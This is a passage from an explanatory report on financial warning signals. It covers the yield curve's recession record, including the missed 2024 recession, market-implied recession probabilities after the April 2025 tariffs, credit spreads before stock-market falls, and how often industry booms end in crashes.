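A curve that has only just inverted therefore implies about a 30% chance of recession. The spread has to fall to about −0.84 before the model puts the chance above 50%. These figures are for a single month a year ahead, while those of Favara and colleagues cover all of the next twelve months, so the two models' percentages aren't directly comparable.

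The simpler rule that every inversion leads to a recession has an impressive record, but the record depends on who is counting. Phillips writes that the three-month curve correctly signalled eight recessions in a row between 1969 and 2020. BMO's *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024), an analysis by a Canadian bank, starts earlier and leaves out the pandemic recession of 2020:

| Measure and period | Recessions signalled | False alarms | Recessions missed |
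|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten-year minus three-month, 1969–2020 (Phillips) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-year minus three-month, 1957–2024 (BMO) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten-year minus two-year, 1980–2024 (BMO) | 5 | 2 | 0 |

A count that starts in 1969 leaves out a false alarm in 1966 and two recessions, in 1957 and 1960, that began without an inversion. The three-month curve's other false alarm is the 2022 inversion. The two-year curve also gave a false alarm in June 1998, when it inverted for one month by an average of 2 basis points. A stricter definition of an inversion would exclude it.

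BMO was right to leave out 2020. The curve inverted in 2019 because investors were worried about slower growth and expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates. That July, the New York Fed's model put the chance of recession at 33%, according to FXStreet's *Recession probability charts* (2019). A recession followed, but it was caused by a virus that no bond investor could have known about. Engstrom and Sharpe point out that it will still count as a correct yield-curve prediction in statistical studies.

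Correct warnings have given only a rough idea of when a recession would start. By BMO's count, recessions began 6 to 17 months after the three-month curve inverted, and 11 to 23 months after the two-year curve did.

### The inversion of 2022

In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly to bring down inflation. The two-year curve inverted in July and the three-month curve in November. In May 2023 the New York Fed's model estimated a 70.85% chance that the economy would be in recession a year later, its highest estimate since 1982, according to Benzinga's *US Economy Alarmed*. The inversion lasted so long that the model's estimate was still 62% in August 2024, according to BMO.

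BMO calculated that, based on past lead times, a recession should have started by June 2024. The two-year curve returned to normal that September, and Phillips dates the end of the three-month inversion to 2025. Angry Bear's *Rethinking the long leading indicators* reported that a recession had still not started by June 2026.

The New York Fed's recession probability has since fallen considerably. In the update of 5 August 2026, the term spread was 0.78 points and the chance of recession in July 2027 was 15.2%. Phillips reported in late September that the spread had widened to about one point, which would lower the probability to about 12%.

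The two-year curve looked much closer to a warning, with a spread of only 0.19 points on 1 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10Y-2Y Treasury Spread Narrows to +19 Basis Points, Raising Recession Signal Risk* (2026). Phillips had attributed the narrowing in September to a strong economy, in which investors expected the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher for longer, pushing up two-year yields. If that is right, a new inversion of the two-year curve would be a weak reason to expect a recession.

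The false alarm of 2024 also made the yield curve's past record look worse. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, fitted a similar model to data from 1960 to 2018. Leaving the pandemic aside, the estimated probability of recession passed 33% for every recession after 1960, with a false alarm for 2024. When Chinn refitted the model to all the data up to 2026, the probability no longer passed 33% for the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, but the false alarm remained. There have been so few recessions that one bad forecast can change the estimates a good deal.

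Chen's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?* covers the United States and seven other rich countries. The curve inverted in 2022 in all of them except Japan, but recessions did not consistently follow. This is somewhat stronger evidence against the signal than the American failure alone, but weaker than seven independent failures would be, because central banks in many countries were raising rates at the same time to fight the same burst of inflation.

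### Explanations offered before and after the miss

In March 2022, before anyone knew the outcome, Engstrom and Sharpe explained why the signal might fail. The two-year curve could flatten because investors expected inflation to be higher over the next two years than over the following eight. Investors might also come to expect an end to rate rises because inflation had eased, rather than because they feared a recession. Inflation did later fall without a recession. They had said only that this was possible, but they deserve some credit for saying so in advance.

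The Chicago Fed article, published in August 2022, was less reassuring. It found that recessions had tended to follow periods when monetary policy was tight and investors expected inflation to fall. At the time, investors expected inflation to fall but policy was still loose, a combination that had not preceded any recession since the early 1960s. In the article's main scenario, the chance of recession rose to about 35% by 2023, similar to the estimate before the 1994 rate rises, which did not lead to a recession. In a second scenario, with tighter policy, it approached 60%. Forecasters then expected the Federal Reserve's rate to be about 3.5% in 2023, but it went above 5%, so actual policy was probably closer to the second scenario.

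Another explanation is that the term premium was unusually low, so the curve could invert without investors expecting large rate cuts. Some people had used this argument to dismiss the inversion of August 2006, and a severe recession began sixteen months later. The Federal Reserve's *Unpredictable Recessions, Accessible Data* (2021) tests the argument directly, using a score that is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a signal that perfectly separates the periods before recessions from all others. The best term spread scored 0.90, and removing the term premium from it lowered the score to 0.82. So there was evidence against this explanation even before the 2022 inversion.

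BMO offered three more reasons in September 2024, after its deadline for a recession had passed:

- The interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy had fallen over the years, which pulled down long-term yields.
- The Federal Reserve's 2% inflation target had made investors less worried about inflation in the distant future.
- The Federal Reserve had bought large amounts of long-term debt, which also lowered long-term yields.

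All three would make the yield curve flatter and easier to invert. But they had been in place for about a decade, so it is harder to justify counting them only after the forecast had failed. The lower neutral rate is a partial exception, since Engstrom and Sharpe had mentioned it in 2022.

The most successful explanation in later tests is that households and companies had relatively light debts. The debt service ratio is the share of their income that goes on interest and repayments. Economists had proposed it as a predictor of recessions by 2018, but used it to explain this miss only afterwards. In Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), Chinn and Laurent Ferrara found that the term spread alone had a fit of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that adding the debt service ratio raised this to 0.57. When they fitted the model only to data from before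 2020, it still signalled the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09, and gave no false alarm for 2024.

That is encouraging, because the outcome in 2024 could not have influenced the estimates, though it could have influenced the choice of variables. Chinn and Ferrara also tried adding the term premium, which made little difference. Adding expected unemployment brought the probability for 2024 below 40%, but the model then missed the recession of 2008–09. Someone who tries enough variables after a wrong forecast is likely to find one that would have prevented the error.

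Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Chen found that including the debt service ratio improved forecasts in five of the eight countries, including the United States, but made them worse in France, Germany and Japan. It substantially raised the estimated chance of recession in Germany, whereas Chinn and Ferrara found that the ratio helped explain why Germany had avoided one. The studies cover different periods, and Chen warns that whether a weak economy counts as a recession can depend on who sets the dates. The next inversion that occurs when debt burdens are low will be a better test.

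Finally, the absence of a recession may have been luck. Econbrowser (2024) listed this possibility in June 2024, along with a recession that had already begun unnoticed, one that was late, and a faulty model. An unnoticed or late recession now looks very unlikely. The New York Fed model's highest estimate of recession risk, for May 2024, still left a 29% chance of no recession, and events with a 29% chance happen often. Luck and a faulty model could both have played a part, and a single episode can't show how much each contributed.

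The Sahm rule, which signals a recession when unemployment rises by a certain amount, failed as well as the yield curve. It gave a warning in 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025) noted. The economy may have been behaving unusually, in ways that misled not only bond investors.

### The tariff shock of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced high tariffs on imports from most countries. Share prices fell sharply and credit spreads widened. Deorukhkar and Varela Donoso (2026), in *Market implied recession probability*, later estimated how likely a recession would have seemed to someone looking at one market at a time. They used daily data to compare each market's changes over a week with past recessions. The table shows the highest probability between 2 and 9 April, and the number of days on which it was above 40%:

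| Market | Highest probability | Days above 40% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected volatility of shares (VIX) | 99% | 7 |
| American shares (S&P 500) | 87% | 6 |
| Spreads on junk bonds | 55% | 3 |
| Spreads on safer corporate bonds | 45% | 2 |

Within a week Trump announced a pause, and the probabilities fell below 20%. Share prices recovered and reached new highs. By 29 January 2026 the probability implied by junk bond spreads was 7%. The bond market's milder warning was more accurate in this case.

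The 99% is Deorukhkar and Varela Donoso's estimate from past patterns, not a forecast that investors made at the time. Expected volatility can jump whenever investors become more uncertain. The estimation method also smooths each day's figure using the days before and after it, so a trader on 4 April could not have calculated exactly the same number.

How long a warning lasts helps to separate scares like this from recessions. In the typical past recession, the recession probability estimated from junk bond spreads was above 40% for 40 days, and the probability estimated from safer bonds was above 40% for 33 days. Deorukhkar and Varela Donoso suggest taking a warning more seriously once it has lasted two or three weeks, but waiting means the forecaster learns of the danger later. The probability from safer bonds typically passed 40% only about a month after the recession's official date.

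They also argue that false alarms often end because governments or central banks step in. In 1977, for example, several markets pointed to a recession, but the Carter administration increased spending and cut taxes. The tariff pause in April 2025 may have worked the same way. If so, the warning could have been reasonable given the tariffs Trump had announced, and wrong only because he changed course. But this defence needs evidence that a recession would otherwise have happened, because someone can point to a helpful policy after almost any false alarm.

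Models based on government yields gave very different recession probabilities that spring. On 15 April 2025, the simpler of two models described by Liberty Street Economics put the chance of a recession starting within a year at 51%. The other, which also included the gap between the three-month yield and its recent average, put it at 75%. The New York Fed's regular model, using June data, put the chance of recession in June 2026 at 28.7%, according to an earlier edition of the bank's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread*.

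The tariffs can't explain the 75%, because that model had given 83% about eighteen months earlier. The models differed in which yields they used and in exactly what they were forecasting. Even a single model's estimate was uncertain. Richard Crump and Nikolay Gospodinov, who wrote the blog article, reshuffled past yields into 999 alternative histories and re-estimated the simpler model on each. About two-thirds of the results were between 39% and 64%, so quoting the 51% alone would have made the forecast sound much more precise than it was.

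### A forecast of certainty and the opposite mistake

In October 2022 Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial news company, published a model estimate that an American recession within twelve months was 100% likely, up from 65% in its previous estimate. No recession had begun by October 2023.

One miss is enough to refute a forecast of 100%, because that forecast leaves no chance of any other outcome. Even if the figure was rounded up from 99.6%, Bloomberg's model gave what actually happened a chance of only 1 in 250. The New York Fed's model had the same miss, but its forecast was far from certain even at its peak.

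Forecasts made from the same kind of evidence also varied in confidence. In March 2023, FXStreet's *The smoke signal is still burning* (2023) gave a 55% chance of recession over the next four quarters based on its preferred probit model, and a 91% chance based on the gap between ten-year and one-year yields. Both forecasts missed, but the 91% forecast was a much more serious error.

Over a longer period and in more countries than these examples cover, economists have usually predicted too few recessions rather than too many. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and counts any year in which the economy shrank as a recession. The average private forecast made in April of the year before predicted only five of the 153 recessions. Forecasters lowered their estimates as a recession approached, but too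 slowly, and they underestimated its depth until the year was nearly over. Official institutions did no better than private economists.

Part of this failure comes from using a single number for growth. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that the economy will shrink by 2% and a 60% chance that it will grow by 2.5%. The average is growth of 0.7%, so An, Jalles and Loungani would count a missed recession, even though the forecaster thought one quite likely. This can't explain all 148 misses, since forecasters were also slow to react to bad news. But it does mean that a warning expressed as a probability can be useful when the headline forecast is not.

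The yield curve may still help predict recessions. Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, tested a simple yield-curve model on American data through 2023, which includes much of the recent inversion. The model still performed relatively well at the longest horizons in a regular survey of professional forecasters.

People often answer market warnings with a joke that the economist Paul Samuelson made about share prices. Commentators had said that falls in the stock market predicted four of the last five recessions. In a *Newsweek* column of September 1966, Samuelson replied that this was an understatement, because Wall Street had "predicted nine out of the last five recessions". People now apply the joke to economists and the yield curve as well.

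A signal that predicted nine of the last five recessions, as Paul Samuelson joked the stock market had, could be quite useful. If all five recessions were among the nine predictions, a recession followed 56% of the warnings, far more often than in an ordinary year. Comparing only the totals, as the joke does, can also hide mistakes. In BMO's tally since 1957, the three-month yield curve gave nine warnings and there were nine recessions, excluding 2020. By Samuelson's method it predicted nine out of nine, although two warnings were false and two recessions came without a warning.

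## Do bond markets turn before stock-market bubbles burst?

Credit spreads had been narrowing when the Bank of England gave its warning in October 2025. By the following summer, commentators were treating wide spreads on Oracle's debt as a sign of trouble. If both narrow and wide spreads count as warnings, it is unclear what spreads would indicate low risk.

Both readings can be right if they apply to different periods. Narrow spreads may mean lenders are taking risks they will regret in a few years, while a sudden widening may mean the losses have begun. There is evidence for each, but much of it concerns bond returns, economic growth and banking crises, and the evidence on share prices is weaker.

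### Who borrows when credit is cheap

Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in *Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns*, start from a simple description of a company's credit spread:

spread = expected loss from default + β × δ

Here δ is the extra return that lenders across the market want for bearing credit risk, and β is how strongly one company's spread responds to it, which is higher for weak companies. If δ falls from two percentage points to one, the spread falls by half a point for a strong company with a β of 0.5 and by two points for a weak company with a β of 2. Because weak companies gain most when δ falls, δ is probably low in a year when they do much of the borrowing.

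A low spread is harder to interpret, because it can also mean that few companies are likely to default. Greenwood and Hanson therefore looked at who was borrowing. For each year from 1962 to 2008, they sorted American companies into ten ranked groups by estimated chance of default. They subtracted the average rank of the companies that borrowed least from the average rank of those that borrowed most. A high number means weak companies were doing more of the borrowing.

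When this number rose by one standard deviation, or about half a group, the return on junk bonds relative to government bonds was about 4.5 percentage points lower over the next year. The number explained 12% of the variation in these relative returns over one year and 29% over three, with most of its predictive power in the first two years. The total amount of borrowing added little to the prediction once Greenwood and Hanson accounted for who was borrowing.

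In 14 separate years, the measure predicted that junk bonds would do worse than government bonds over the following three years, by a statistically clear margin. They did worse in 13 of those cases. The three-year periods overlap, and Greenwood and Hanson fitted the model to the same years, so this record is weaker evidence than it seems. But the measure was also more accurate than a simple historical average when they used only earlier data for each forecast.

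Weak companies borrowed more after periods with few defaults, which fits the idea that lenders were too optimistic and expected the good times to last. They also borrowed more when government yields were low, perhaps because fund managers were looking for higher returns elsewhere. Greenwood and Hanson couldn't rule out a third explanation, that investors knowingly accept less reward for risk when the economy is strong, but this does not easily account for the years in which the predicted reward was negative.

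The measure gave a warning to people who owned junk bonds, but Greenwood and Hanson found that it had little ability to forecast the stock market. This was so even though the borrowers were unusually weak before both stock-market falls, in 1997–98 and again in 2005–07.

### From cheap credit to slower growth

Cheap credit could still hurt shareholders indirectly, by leading to a weaker economy. López-Salido, Stein and Zakrajšek (2017), in *Credit-Market Sentiment and the Business Cycle*, tested the link between credit and the economy using American data from 1929 to 2015. To explain growth in 2007, for example, they would use the credit spread at the end of 2005 and junk bonds' share of new bonds that year to predict how much spreads would widen during 2007. They would then test whether the predicted widening went with slower growth in 2007 and 2008.

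If spreads widen in 2007 and the economy shrinks in 2008, lenders may simply have seen the recession coming. Using old information reduces this problem, because a widening that was predictable from conditions in 2005 is less likely to reflect news about 2008.

In the first step, a spread one percentage point narrower at the end of 2005 would raise the predicted widening during 2007 by about a quarter of a percentage point. The two predictors together explained only 10% of the variation in changes in spreads, so the timing of any particular widening was still mostly unpredictable.

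The effect on growth was fairly large. López-Salido and colleagues compared a year at the 25th percentile of predicted widening with one at the 75th, a difference of about 30 basis points:

| Effect over two years | 1952–2015 | 1929–2015 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Growth in output per person | −1.2 points | −3.2 points |
| Unemployment rate | +0.8 points | about +1.5 points |

The Great Depression accounts for much of the difference between the columns, and the postwar figures are a better guide to a modern economy. But they don't prove that tighter credit caused the slowdown. Companies might build too many houses or factories in an optimistic period, and the economy might then slow because nobody needs more of them. However, López-Salido and colleagues found that companies later replaced some of their borrowing with new shares, as one would expect if lenders had become less willing to lend.

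They also found that the variables that helped to forecast spreads had "essentially no predictive power" for share returns. This is a problem for the argument that cheap credit leads to a stock-market crash through its effect on the economy.

The amount of lending may predict share returns slightly better than the price of lending does. *Is Risk Mispriced* (2023) uses data for 17 countries over 140 years and finds that a one-standard-deviation rise in credit growth was associated with an expected return on shares about 2 percentage points lower, relative to safe assets. That difference matters to a pension fund, but it is small compared with the market's ordinary movements. American share returns had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points a year in the data López-Salido and colleagues used.

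### Spreads before banking crises

The United States has had only two major financial crises in the past century, too few to show a pattern. Krishnamurthy and Muir (2017), in *How Credit Cycles across a Financial Crisis*, collected credit spreads from 19 countries over about 150 years, including old prices of bonds traded in London. Because one country's bonds may be much riskier than another's, they divided each spread by its country's average spread.

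In the years before a crisis, spreads were about 20% below average. They then rose sharply, to about 50% above average in the year after the crisis began. In a country where the spread was usually 200 basis points, this would mean a rise from 160 to 300. Before the crisis, credit had also been growing faster than usual. If this were only because borrowers wanted more money, spreads should have risen too, so fast credit growth with low spreads suggests that lenders had become more willing to lend.

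This comparison starts from known crises and works backward, so it leaves out calm periods that weren't followed by one. Krishnamurthy and Muir therefore also tested whether calm periods predicted crises. Several years of unusually narrow spreads and rapid credit growth raised the chance of a crisis, and the two together were a better signal than either alone. But the results were considerably weaker when they used only the data available at each date.

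They did not find that the same conditions predicted ordinary recessions, and they say their results do not confirm those of López-Salido and colleagues. The two studies cover different countries and periods and measure cheap credit differently, so both results could be correct for their own data. Still, the claim that narrow spreads lead to slower growth is less well supported outside the United States.

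Krishnamurthy and Muir also found that, in crises, output fell most when spreads jumped after rapid credit growth. Banks that have lent heavily are more vulnerable to losses, and a jump in spreads roughly measures those losses. The failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998 disrupted markets but had no measurable effect on the wider economy. They argue that the financial system was not especially fragile then, whereas it was in 2008.

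### Why the same measure can point both ways

The excess bond premium shows that a spread's meaning depends on the horizon. A *high* premium has gone with a higher chance of recession within twelve months. But when López-Salido and colleagues used the premium in place of their own predictors, with data from 1973 to 2015, a *low* premium predicted wider spreads and slower growth about two years later.

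These findings are compatible. Suppose the premium is very low in 2030, jumps in 2032, and a recession starts a few months after that. A test with a two-year horizon will link the recession to the low premium of 2030, and a test with a one-year horizon will link it to the high premium of 2032.

Narrow spreads are therefore weak evidence that risk is building up, and they don't show when trouble will come. A sudden widening is evidence that trouble may be arriving, but it could also be a passing scare. Spreads usually peak too late to give early warning. According to MUFG's *Corporate credit spreads rarely peak in advance of recessions* (2022), in 17 of the 18 American recessions since 1920, spreads peaked after the recession had started, typically five or six months later.

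### Eight widenings and what shares did next

The table applies a simple rule to show how a sudden widening of the bond spread has worked as a warning about shares. The spread is the yield on bonds rated Baa by Moody's, near the bottom of the safer grades, minus the ten-year government yield. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Moody's Seasoned Baa Corporate Bond Yield Relative to Yield on 10-Year Treasury* gives this spread for each month since 1953. A month counts as a warning when its spread is about 50 basis points or more above the low of the previous year.

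Share prices are month-end values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and exclude dividends. All figures are approximate.

| Warning | Spread: earlier low → warning month (basis points) | Shares compared with recent peak | Change after one year | Change after two years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| September 1998 | 150 → 230 | −14% | +26% | +41% |
| April 2000 | 170 → 240 | −5% | −14% | −26% |
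| September 2007 | 160 → 210 | −2% | −24% | −31% |
| August 2011 | 260 → 310 | −11% | +15% | +34% |
| May 2015 | 220 → 270 | −1% | 0% | +14% |
| December 2018 | 170 → 230 | −14% | +29% | +50% |
| March 2020 | 200 → 340 | −24% | +54% | +75% |
| May 2022 | 170 → 220 | −14% | +1% | +28% |

Two years after the warning, shares were lower in two cases and higher in six. American shares rise over most two-year periods anyway, so one might expect a similar result without a warning. Only the September 2007 warning came shortly before a crash in the whole index, which fell 57% from its October peak by March 2009. The S&P 500 fell about 37% within two years of its March 2000 peak, just short of the 40% threshold, though internet shares fell much further.

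In five of the eight cases, shares had already fallen by more than 10% when the warning came. Some of the later gains were therefore recoveries from falls that happened before the warning. Someone who sold in March 2020 had already taken most of the loss and then missed the rebound.

The one- and two-year figures also do not show falls in between. Shares were almost unchanged a year after May 2015, but by February 2016, when the Baa spread was about 360 basis points, they had fallen 14% from their peak. That warning was correct for an investor who only wanted to know whether a correction was coming.

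Eight cases are too few to estimate how often such warnings are false, and the list is incomplete. The same rule would also pick out widenings in 2001, 2002 and 2010. A threshold of 100 basis points would have removed most of the false alarms, but it would have delayed the 2007 warning until early 2008, when shares were already well below their peak. Because the index covers the whole market, a bubble in one industry can burst without affecting it much. The index can also fall for reasons unrelated to a bubble.

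Spread levels are hard to compare across decades. In the calm before the 2011 warning, the lowest spread was 260 basis points, which was higher than the spread that counted as a warning in 1998. Knowing that spreads are "still below 250" is therefore of little use without knowing their recent history.

### Was 1998 an early warning of 2000?

The dot-com boom is the usual example of an early warning from the bond market. Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August 1998, and LTCM then nearly collapsed. The Baa spread rose from about 150 basis points in late 1997 to about 265 in October 1998. The S&P 500 peaked on 24 March 2000, about 18 months after the warning in the table.

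During those 18 months the S&P 500 rose by another 50%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index almost tripled. The S&P 500 did not end a month below its September 1998 level until June 2002, so an investor who sold at the warning would have had to wait almost four years to buy back at a lower month-end price, ignoring dividends and interest.

The 1998 widening may be unrelated to the 2000 peak. By January 2000 the Baa spread had fallen back to about 170 basis points, close to its level before Russia's default. It widened again that spring, and the table's next warning came in April, a month after the peak. If the two episodes are unrelated, the 1998 warning was a false alarm and the April warning came too late to predict the peak.

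The early warning looks stronger on other measures. In the sample of fairly safe companies that Campbell and Taksler studied, the average spread was still much wider in 1999 than in 1996. The Baa series may also exaggerate the narrowing, because it compares ten-year government bonds with corporate bonds that mostly have longer left to run. A change in the gap between ten-year and thirty-year government yields can therefore change the Baa spread even when credit risk stays the same.

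Greenwood and Hanson's measure gives some support to the view that bond markets give early warning of a crash. Weak companies were borrowing heavily in 1997 and 1998, and junk bonds then did badly, as the measure would suggest. But the warning came at least 18 months before the bubble burst, and the most speculative shares tripled in the meantime, so it gave shareholders little help in deciding when to sell.

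### March 2020: a widening that the Federal Reserve reversed

When the pandemic reached the United States, investors rushed to turn their assets into cash. The average spread on junk bonds reached 815 basis points in March 2020, according to Indexology Blog's *The Fed's Corporate Bond Purchases and Their Impact on Corporate Bond Issuance* (2020). Companies' net sales of new junk bonds that month were 40% lower than in March 2019.

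On 23 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy the bonds of relatively safe companies, including bonds that investors already held. It had never offered to buy existing corporate bonds. On 9 April it extended the offer to some companies that had just lost their safer ratings. Bordo (2020) points out that the Treasury had agreed to cover credit losses, a guarantee the Federal Reserve did not have in the 2008 crisis.

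Spreads narrowed and companies began to sell bonds again well before the Federal Reserve made its first purchases, which were of bond funds, on 12 May. In the second quarter, net sales of junk bonds were 80% higher than a year earlier.

The Federal Reserve announced several other emergency programmes at about the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of this one. It allowed the Fed to buy only bonds with at most five years left to run. In *The Fed Takes on Corporate Credit Risk*, Gilchrist, Wei and colleagues compared bonds from the same company on either side of that limit, over short periods around each announcement. After they adjusted for the panic having hit short-term bonds hardest, bonds just inside the limit gained no more than those just outside it.

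The announcements therefore seem to have worked mainly by calming investors in general. Gilchrist and colleagues found that spreads narrowed almost entirely because investors wanted less reward for bearing risk, rather than because defaults became less likely. The purchases themselves had a small additional effect. Several hours after the Federal Reserve bought a bond, that bond's spread was about 3 basis points lower than the spreads of similar bonds the Fed couldn't buy.

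Share prices reached their low on the day of the first announcement. The other programmes and the government's spending plans also helped the recovery, so the timing doesn't prove that support for corporate bonds caused it. But as with the tariff pause of April 2025, a change of policy probably removed much of the danger behind the warning, in this case that credit would dry up.

Investors may now expect the Federal Reserve to step in again, and that expectation would keep spreads narrower in a future panic. But the Federal Reserve might not step in if the trouble were confined to one industry or if inflation were high. Forecasters could therefore be just as wrong to treat 2020 as the normal pattern as to assume that every widening of spreads is another 2007.

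### Does credit lead equity?

The evidence mostly suggests that, over days and weeks, share prices move before credit markets do. Traders sometimes say the opposite, that "credit leads equity", meaning that bond investors notice trouble before shareholders do. Norden and Weber (2004) found in daily and weekly data from 2000 to 2002 that share returns led changes in both bond spreads and the prices of credit default swaps (CDS). Tolikas and Topaloglou (2017) found that shares reflected default risk faster than CDS in North America, Europe, the UK and Asia.

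Which market moves first can depend on how risky the borrower is. Fung, Sierra and colleagues, in *Are the U.S. Stock Market and Credit Default Swap Market Related?*, studied the American market from 2001 to 2007. Share prices led the credit default swap (CDS) index for safer companies, but for riskier companies each market helped predict the other.

Lenders to weak companies have much more reason to follow the news closely than lenders to strong ones. Suppose a company is worth $200 million and owes $100 million. If it loses $20 million, its shares lose a fifth of their value, but its lenders may hardly react because it is still worth far more than it owes. If the company were worth only $110 million, the same loss would wipe out the shareholders and cost the lenders $10 million.

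These studies don't settle what happens over months. The bond market could react a day late to each piece of news and still turn first at the end of a boom, if lenders became cautious while shareholders stayed optimistic. This is roughly what happened in 2007, when the Baa spread widened in August and September and the S&P 500 reached its final peak on 9 October. In most of the other cases in the table, shares had already fallen a good deal by the time the spread widened enough to count as a warning.

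Over periods of years, cheap credit has helped to predict poor bond returns and, in the United States, slower growth, but neither of the American studies found it much use for predicting share returns. The claim that credit leads equity fits 2007 well, and fits 2000 if one counts from 1998, but it has little support as a general rule.

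## How much does a boom raise the chance of a crash?

Credit spreads have been a poor guide to when share prices will fall. A very large rise in share prices has been a better warning, at least for a single industry. In the United States, industries whose shares had more than doubled in two years crashed within the next two years about half the time. Yet investors who bought after the rise broke even on average, so economists still argue about whether anyone can identify a bubble in advance.

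### Fama's challenge

Fama doubted that anyone could reliably identify a bubble. In a 2016 interview, which Greenwood and colleagues quote, he asked for a systematic way to do so, and said one would have to be able to "predict that there is some end to it".

The usual evidence for bubbles can't meet this challenge, because histories of bubbles mostly describe booms that ended badly and don't show how often booms end well. Even a warning that comes true may arrive too early to be useful. Fama pointed out that Robert Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and that prices then doubled before they fell.

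Greenwood and colleagues therefore started with booms and looked at what followed. They sorted American companies into 48 industries and searched the years from 1928 to 2012 for "run-ups". An industry had a run-up in the first month in which it met three conditions:

- Its shares had returned at least 100% over the past two years.
- They had beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years.
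- They had returned at least 50% over the past five years.

If the market had returned 40%, for example, the industry needed a return of at least 140%. The five-year condition excluded industries that had only recovered from an earlier collapse. Once an industry qualified, it could not qualify again for two years, which kept one long boom from counting many times.

Of the 40 run-ups, 21 were followed by a crash (a fall of at least 40% from a peak) within two years. The base rate, or the chance of a crash in any two-year period regardless of what came before, was 14%.

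Greenwood and colleagues repeated the test with larger and smaller run-ups, and with shares in other countries from 1987 to 2012:

| Gain over two years, both outright and relative to the market | American run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups in other countries | Share that crashed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any two-year period (base rate) | – | 14% | – | 24% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
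| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Outside the United States, 53 of the 107 run-ups of at least 100% crashed. Crashes were more common there to begin with, so a run-up only doubled the risk, compared with nearly quadrupling it in the United States. The foreign cases are not a fully separate test, because the technology boom of the late 1990s and the commodity boom of 2007 and 2008 appear in many countries.

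Greenwood and colleagues found that industries that had just had a run-up were much more likely to crash than industries with similar past volatility that had not. Volatility might still explain part of the pattern, because volatile shares both double and crash more often than steady ones.

### Why the average return was not very low

If more than half of these industries crashed, one might expect investors who bought them to have lost money on average. They didn't, because the other industries did so well:

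| American run-ups | Average return after one year | After two years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 21 that crashed | −5% | −42% |
| 19 that did not crash | +21% | +46% |
| All 40 | +7% | 0% |

The average two-year return is (21 × −42% + 19 × 46%)/40, or roughly zero. A forecaster could have correctly judged a crash more likely than not and still have had no reason to expect a loss on average.

Losses were also limited because the 21 industries that crashed kept rising for an average of six months after they qualified, and gained 30% by their peak. An investor who bought for $100 when an industry qualified would have had $130 at the peak and $78 after a 40% fall, a loss of 22%. The falls averaged 60%, so many buyers lost heavily. But only 13 of the 40 industries were at least 40% below their starting price at the end of the two years.

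Individual cases differ widely from the averages. Computer hardware shares qualified in March 1999, rose another 113% over 17 months, and then fell by 68%. Coal shares qualified in June 2008, at their peak, and lost 72% within a year. Precious metal shares qualified in December 1979, more than doubled in nine months, and then fell by almost half. This counts as a crash, although the shares finished the two years 9% higher than they started. German technology shares qualified 23 months before their peak.

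Someone who bet against every industry as soon as it qualified would have profited quickly from coal but faced ruinous losses on computer hardware before it crashed. Greenwood and colleagues separated the nine crashes that began within three months from the other twelve. After one year, the average return was −41% in the early crashes and +22% in the later ones, so many correct warnings would have looked wrong for at least a year. After two years, the average returns were −49% and −37%.

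A return of zero is also poor by the standards of the stock market. Over an average two-year period, American industries earned 21 percentage points more than safe government debt. After a run-up they earned 10 points less. Greenwood and colleagues tested whether the −10 differed from zero and found that it could easily be due to chance. But it is 31 points below the usual 21, and that gap is more than two and a half times the standard error (the typical size of the error that chance causes in an estimate) implied by their results. This comparison is less favourable to Fama than the test against zero, though the standard error is itself uncertain because there were so few separate booms.

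The shortfall came mostly from the market as a whole. Industry run-ups tended to happen during general rallies, and the whole market returned 0% over the two years after them. Investors who sold the booming industry and bought other shares would have gained nothing on average, while those who moved into government debt would have earned about 10 percentage points more. Fama was right that a doubling does not predict that an industry will do worse than other shares, but it may still be a bad sign for shares in general.

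### Do booms also make further booms more likely?

Greenwood and colleagues found that the chance of a further boom fell slightly with the size of the run-up, while the chance of a crash rose. They counted how often an industry beat government debt by at least 40 percentage points over the next two years. This happened after 20% of the 50% run-ups, 18% of the 100% run-ups and 13% of the 150% run-ups. If a run-up only showed that an industry had become volatile, large gains should have become more likely as well as large losses.

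But the comparison isn't quite even. A fall of 40% from any peak counts as a crash whenever it happens, while a gain counts as a boom only if it remains at the end of the two years. Precious metals therefore count as a crash but not a boom, even though they first rose by 108%.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*. They first extended the industry test to 2024, which gave 48 run-ups, and repeated it on data from 1871 to 1938, which gave 52. In both periods, prices were flat on average after a run-up, much as Greenwood and colleagues had found.

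They then looked at industries that had doubled in 12 months and compared the next year's returns with an ordinary year's. Both a crash and another boom were more likely than usual. Their explanation is that industries that suddenly double are in a volatile phase. In the data since 1926, average returns after these booms were clearly below normal, but the difference disappeared once they subtracted the whole market's return. This agrees with the earlier evidence that poor returns after a run-up were mostly market-wide.

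The studies disagree about further gains, but both found that crashes became more likely after a boom. If Goetzmann and colleagues are right, an investor who sells at that point also gives up an unusually good chance of a large profit.

### Which booms crashed

Greenwood and colleagues also asked whether investors could have told the 21 crashes from the 19 other run-ups beforehand. They compared 11 features of the industries and their booms. In the American data, six differed by enough to be of interest:

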